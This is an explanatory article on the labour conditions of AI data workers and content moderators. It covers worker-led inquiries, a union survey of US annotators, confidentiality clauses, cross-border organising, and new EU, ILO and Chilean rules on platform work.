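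In *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, Miceli, Dinika and colleagues explain how they adapted it. The co-authors include Kauffman, the former Mechanical Turk worker, and Timnit Gebru, who helped invent datasheets. The team recruits only people who already take part in organising, partly because they understand the risks and have others to turn to.

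Each recruit works 50 to 70 hours over two to three months at €35 an hour, for a total of €1,750 to €2,450. The organisers chose this rate because it is about what an entry-level researcher earns in Germany, and because they couldn't afford more. One hour at this rate pays more than the $20 a week that the Venezuelans in Miceli and Posada's study earned on average.

The organisers teach the workers research methods and give each one an adviser. Each worker also manages a budget for paying interviewees, illustrators and translators. Local lawyers check each worker's piece before publication, and the team can blur faces or distort voices. The workers decide whether to use their real names, and they own the finished work. Anyone may reuse it with credit, so journalists can quote a worker without asking for another interview about painful experiences.

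The inquiry does not need any employer's approval. In the earlier documentation workshops, managers in Buenos Aires turned down a workers-only session.

### Eleven tickets home

Botlhokwa Ranta moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. She joined the project with three colleagues, but they wanted to study different things and didn't always get along, so they split up. Ranta interviewed other migrant women at Sama about sexual and gender-based violence and about their dependence on work visas. She published their accounts in an illustrated zine, *The Unknown Women of Content Moderation*.

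Moderators from abroad took home more than their Kenyan colleagues, but Ranta's interviews showed that a woman whose visa depends on her job risks much more by complaining or leaving than a local colleague does.

Ranta had never done anything like these interviews before, and going over stories of sexual violence retraumatised her. The organisers found a therapist for her and the other researchers, but only after the harm had started. Counselling is now one of the project's safeguards.

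During her research, Ranta learned that a group of dismissed migrant workers were stranded in Nairobi with debts, unpaid rent and expiring visas. She began helping them, and the organisers brought in other groups. Together they set up a fund that paid for new passports and tickets home for 11 women.

### A podcast recorded in German

Three moderators in Essen reviewed Facebook and Instagram posts for Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcing firm. They rewrote Marx's questions to fit their workplace and added some about work-life balance and turning moderation into a proper profession. Then they asked colleagues the questions in a podcast.

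All three had signed strict confidentiality agreements, but they decided to name Telus and Meta. They used pseudonyms and distorted their voices. They also spoke German, because their accents in English might have identified them.

In the podcast, the three moderators also complain that their own union, ver.di, one of Germany's largest, gave them no legal protection. An outsider could easily have missed this, because research on moderation mostly looks at employers and clients, and the union had little reason to publicise it. A letter to members of the European Parliament set out the moderators' demands, and Miceli read it aloud at a hearing.

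### Filming the housework

In late 2026 the project published an account by Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile who films her household chores so developers can train robots on the footage. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that Opazo examines how this work affects her.

Companies describe the same kind of work in terms of equipment and hours. In an advertisement titled *AI Training Specialist (Egocentric Video)* (2026), Toloka asks people in Chile to strap a phone to their head and film themselves washing dishes, vacuuming or folding laundry, and calls this "not a job". Micro1, another company that buys such videos, provides headgear and a list of tasks and expects at least ten hours of footage a week, according to Hisparob's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. Opazo, who may work for neither company, focuses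 on how it feels to do the dishes for a camera, which a company that needs footage has little reason to ask about.

Housework was the original example of invisible work. Here a company pays for it, but only when it is filmed. Ten hours of varied chores a week may be more than a small flat needs, in which case people would be doing some of the cleaning only to train the robot.

Other inquiries add details that existing figures leave out. Alexis Chávez, a Venezuelan who worked on Mechanical Turk, describes being paid in Amazon gift cards and having to go through complicated exchanges to turn them into usable currency. Hara and colleagues measured earnings on the platform in dollars. A worker who has to sell a $10 card for $8 loses a fifth of the pay, and that loss doesn't appear in a log of task prices.

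Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region, had to sort images of the war there. Miceli and Dinika report in *Data Workers' Inquiry* that she often recognised the places and people in them. With a target of 50 seconds per item, moderators get no extra time for such a video.

For her inquiry, Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, made an animated film with advice from other platform workers. They agreed on three main problems, which *Life of a Latin American Data Worker* (Fuentes, 2024) lists as scarce work, unpredictable hours and poor pay. Academic studies had already found all three, so the film and a joint statement mattered more for letting the workers state their own priorities. Fuentes went on to testify at the European Parliament.

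### Fifteen dollars an hour, plus waiting

The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study from the United States, used a more conventional method. The campaign group TechEquity and the union's branch for workers at Google's parent company surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15.

| Finding | Share of those surveyed |
|---|---|
| Regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for | 87% |
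| Worry about meeting their financial responsibilities | 86% |
| Wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| Wait more than eight hours a week | 26% |
| Receive pay when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Rely on public assistance, mostly for food or health care | 25% |
| Have health insurance from their employer | 23% |

The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year by the report's calculation, based on 52 weeks of work. Anyone whose projects stop for a month earns less. Someone who also waits eight unpaid hours a week gets $435 for 37 hours, or about $11.76 an hour.

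The lack of training is also a problem for the data. More than half of the workers with a set time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater who doesn't understand a task and has no time to work it out will still submit an answer, and a developer may train a model on it.

The union concludes that American data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. The comparison is convincing for unpaid waiting and poor training, but less so for pay. Although fifteen dollars buys less in Ohio than in Nairobi, it is about ten times what Sama's moderators took home in 2022.

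### Whom the evidence leaves out

The study's 160 respondents were people whom a union and a campaign group could reach, because nobody has a list of American data workers from which to draw a random sample. With a random sample of that size, the figure of 86% who worry about money would be accurate to within about five percentage points. But workers with a grievance had more reason to take part, and there is no way to calculate how much this raised the figures.

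The Data Workers' Inquiry is even more selective, because it requires recruits to be involved in organising. It is unlikely to include the people in the Nairobi trial who earned more and were happier with their lives after a referral to Sama.

Its organisers don't claim to be neutral. Miceli and colleagues argue that every choice of method is political, that workers are the experts on their own conditions, and that research should help them change those conditions. Recruited workers also interview their colleagues, so an inquiry draws on more than one person's experience. The organisers acknowledge that their own politics can interfere with the research. When one recruit supported free-market policies and criticised socialism, they asked themselves whether they had assumed that workers would agree with them.

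This is a good answer to the charge of hidden bias, since readers know the project's purpose and can allow for it. Even so, testimony can establish that something happens and explain how, but not how common it is. One gift card is enough to show that Mechanical Turk paid in gift cards, but 21 inquiries can't show what share of moderators have been stranded abroad.

There are other reasons for caution. Lawyers check the pieces to protect workers from being sued, but this doesn't verify every fact. Readers can't question an anonymous speaker, and the employer's side is often missing. The pay could also encourage recruits to tell the organisers what they want to hear, though the recruit who criticised socialism evidently didn't feel obliged to do so.

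Researchers could usefully combine surveys and inquiries. After reading Ranta and Chávez, they would know to ask a larger sample about visas and the form in which people are paid.

### "I work for a call centre"

Confidentiality clauses make this evidence harder to collect. One moderator told Miceli and Dinika that her agreement prevented her from describing her job even to her psychotherapist. She said "I work for a call centre" instead, and the counselling didn't help.

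The clauses also keep workers from finding one another. People who can't say what they do can't easily compare pay or learn that a colleague has the same complaint. Fuentes and her peers decided not to name any platform in their film, which protected them but made it harder for viewers to put pressure on a particular company.

In the United States, most private-sector employees have a legal right to discuss pay and conditions with one another, whatever agreements they have signed, but independent contractors don't. Communications Workers of America wants companies to let data workers organise without fear of breaking these agreements.

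A confidentiality clause needs to cover only technical details to protect a client's trade secrets. It could exempt conversations about working conditions and anything a worker tells a doctor, a lawyer or a union.

### From Essen to Nairobi

Some workers have gone from describing their conditions to organising. Former and current moderators formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, and Richard Mathenge made a documentary about it for the inquiry. Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan data worker, helped found the Data Labelers Association. In Data Workers' Inquiry, she describes how the works council in Essen advised the founders and recorded a message for the launch. Siasa Place, a Kenyan civic organisation, supported the founders from the beginning.

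A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them, and in Germany it has a legal say in matters such as working hours and software that monitors staff. Moderators have set up councils at Telus, Majorel and TikTok. Kenyan annotators could copy the Essen council's tactics but not its legal powers, and platform freelancers can't elect a council even in Germany. An association can still speak for both groups, but unlike a works council, it has no legal right to make a company negotiate.

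In late November 2026, more than 100 people attended the online launch of Data Workers United, a network meant to connect such groups across countries. Its backers are DAIR, the Berlin organisation Superrr, and data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, the United States and Germany. It is funded by the Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, part of the philanthropic network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam.

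Dachwitz reports that one participant asked how to organise where no community exists yet. A Venezuelan worker advised talking to others and gathering information, and a Kenyan suggested looking for people going through the same thing. Over the next two years, the network plans to offer training and support in labour disputes, and it hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027.

Philanthropic money makes sense for people who earn too little to pay much in dues, but the network could shrink if the funder loses interest. The Sama moderators' lawsuits have already lasted longer than the two years the network has planned for.

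### Two new sets of rules for platforms

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Under the directive, people whose work is directed and controlled by a platform are presumed to be employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also explain their automated decisions, have a person review important ones, and give workers a private way to contact each other. Private contact could help with the isolation that Data Workers United is trying to overcome.

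The rules on automated management also protect people who really are self-employed. Gaudio and Nogarede (2025), in *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, welcome that workers' representatives can use these rights too. But they object that the directive covers only platform work, although ordinary employers now use similar software.

The International Labour Organization's conference adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) confirms that the convention covers online data labelling and content moderation. Governments must make sure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how the workers do their work and are paid. The rights to organise, to bargain collectively and to have a safe workplace apply even to the self-employed.

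The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and they then have to put it into their own law. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* calls the convention's scope a win for workers but says labour groups had to drop or weaken several demands.

Neither set of rules fits the whole range of data workers:

| Worker | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer in France on a platform such as Outlier | Yes, if the company meets the definition of a platform | If France ratifies it |
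| Venezuelan freelancer living in Colombia | No, the work takes place outside the EU | If Colombia ratifies it |
| Annotator employed by Sama in Nairobi | No | Probably not, since Sama is an ordinary employer |
| Moderator employed by Telus in Essen | Probably not, but has a works council | Probably not |
| Unpaid Aya volunteer | No | Probably not |

The definition of a platform could decide many cases. The ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* (2026) defines a digital labour platform as one that uses automated decision-making systems. An outsourcing firm whose managers assign tasks would not meet this definition, but one that uses software to assign them might. Clients could also move work from platforms to outsourcing offices, where workers would have to rely on ordinary labour law.

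The rules also deal mainly with the relationship between a worker and a platform. *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, an assessment of the draft by Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues, distinguishes problems that come from being a platform contractor from those that come from the nature of AI work. Classifying workers correctly can help with unpaid hours, but it doesn't by itself limit how many violent videos they have to watch. The right to a safe workplace might set such a limit.

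Chile has had its own platform law since 2022. OnLabor's *Governing Platform Work* explains that the law distinguishes dependent from independent workers without presuming anyone is an employee. Legislators wrote it for services in a particular geographic area, such as deliveries and taxi rides, so it probably doesn't cover a person who films chores at home and uploads the video. If Chile ratifies the convention, and the company that buys the videos counts as a platform, advertising the work as "not a job" will no longer settle what the worker is owed.
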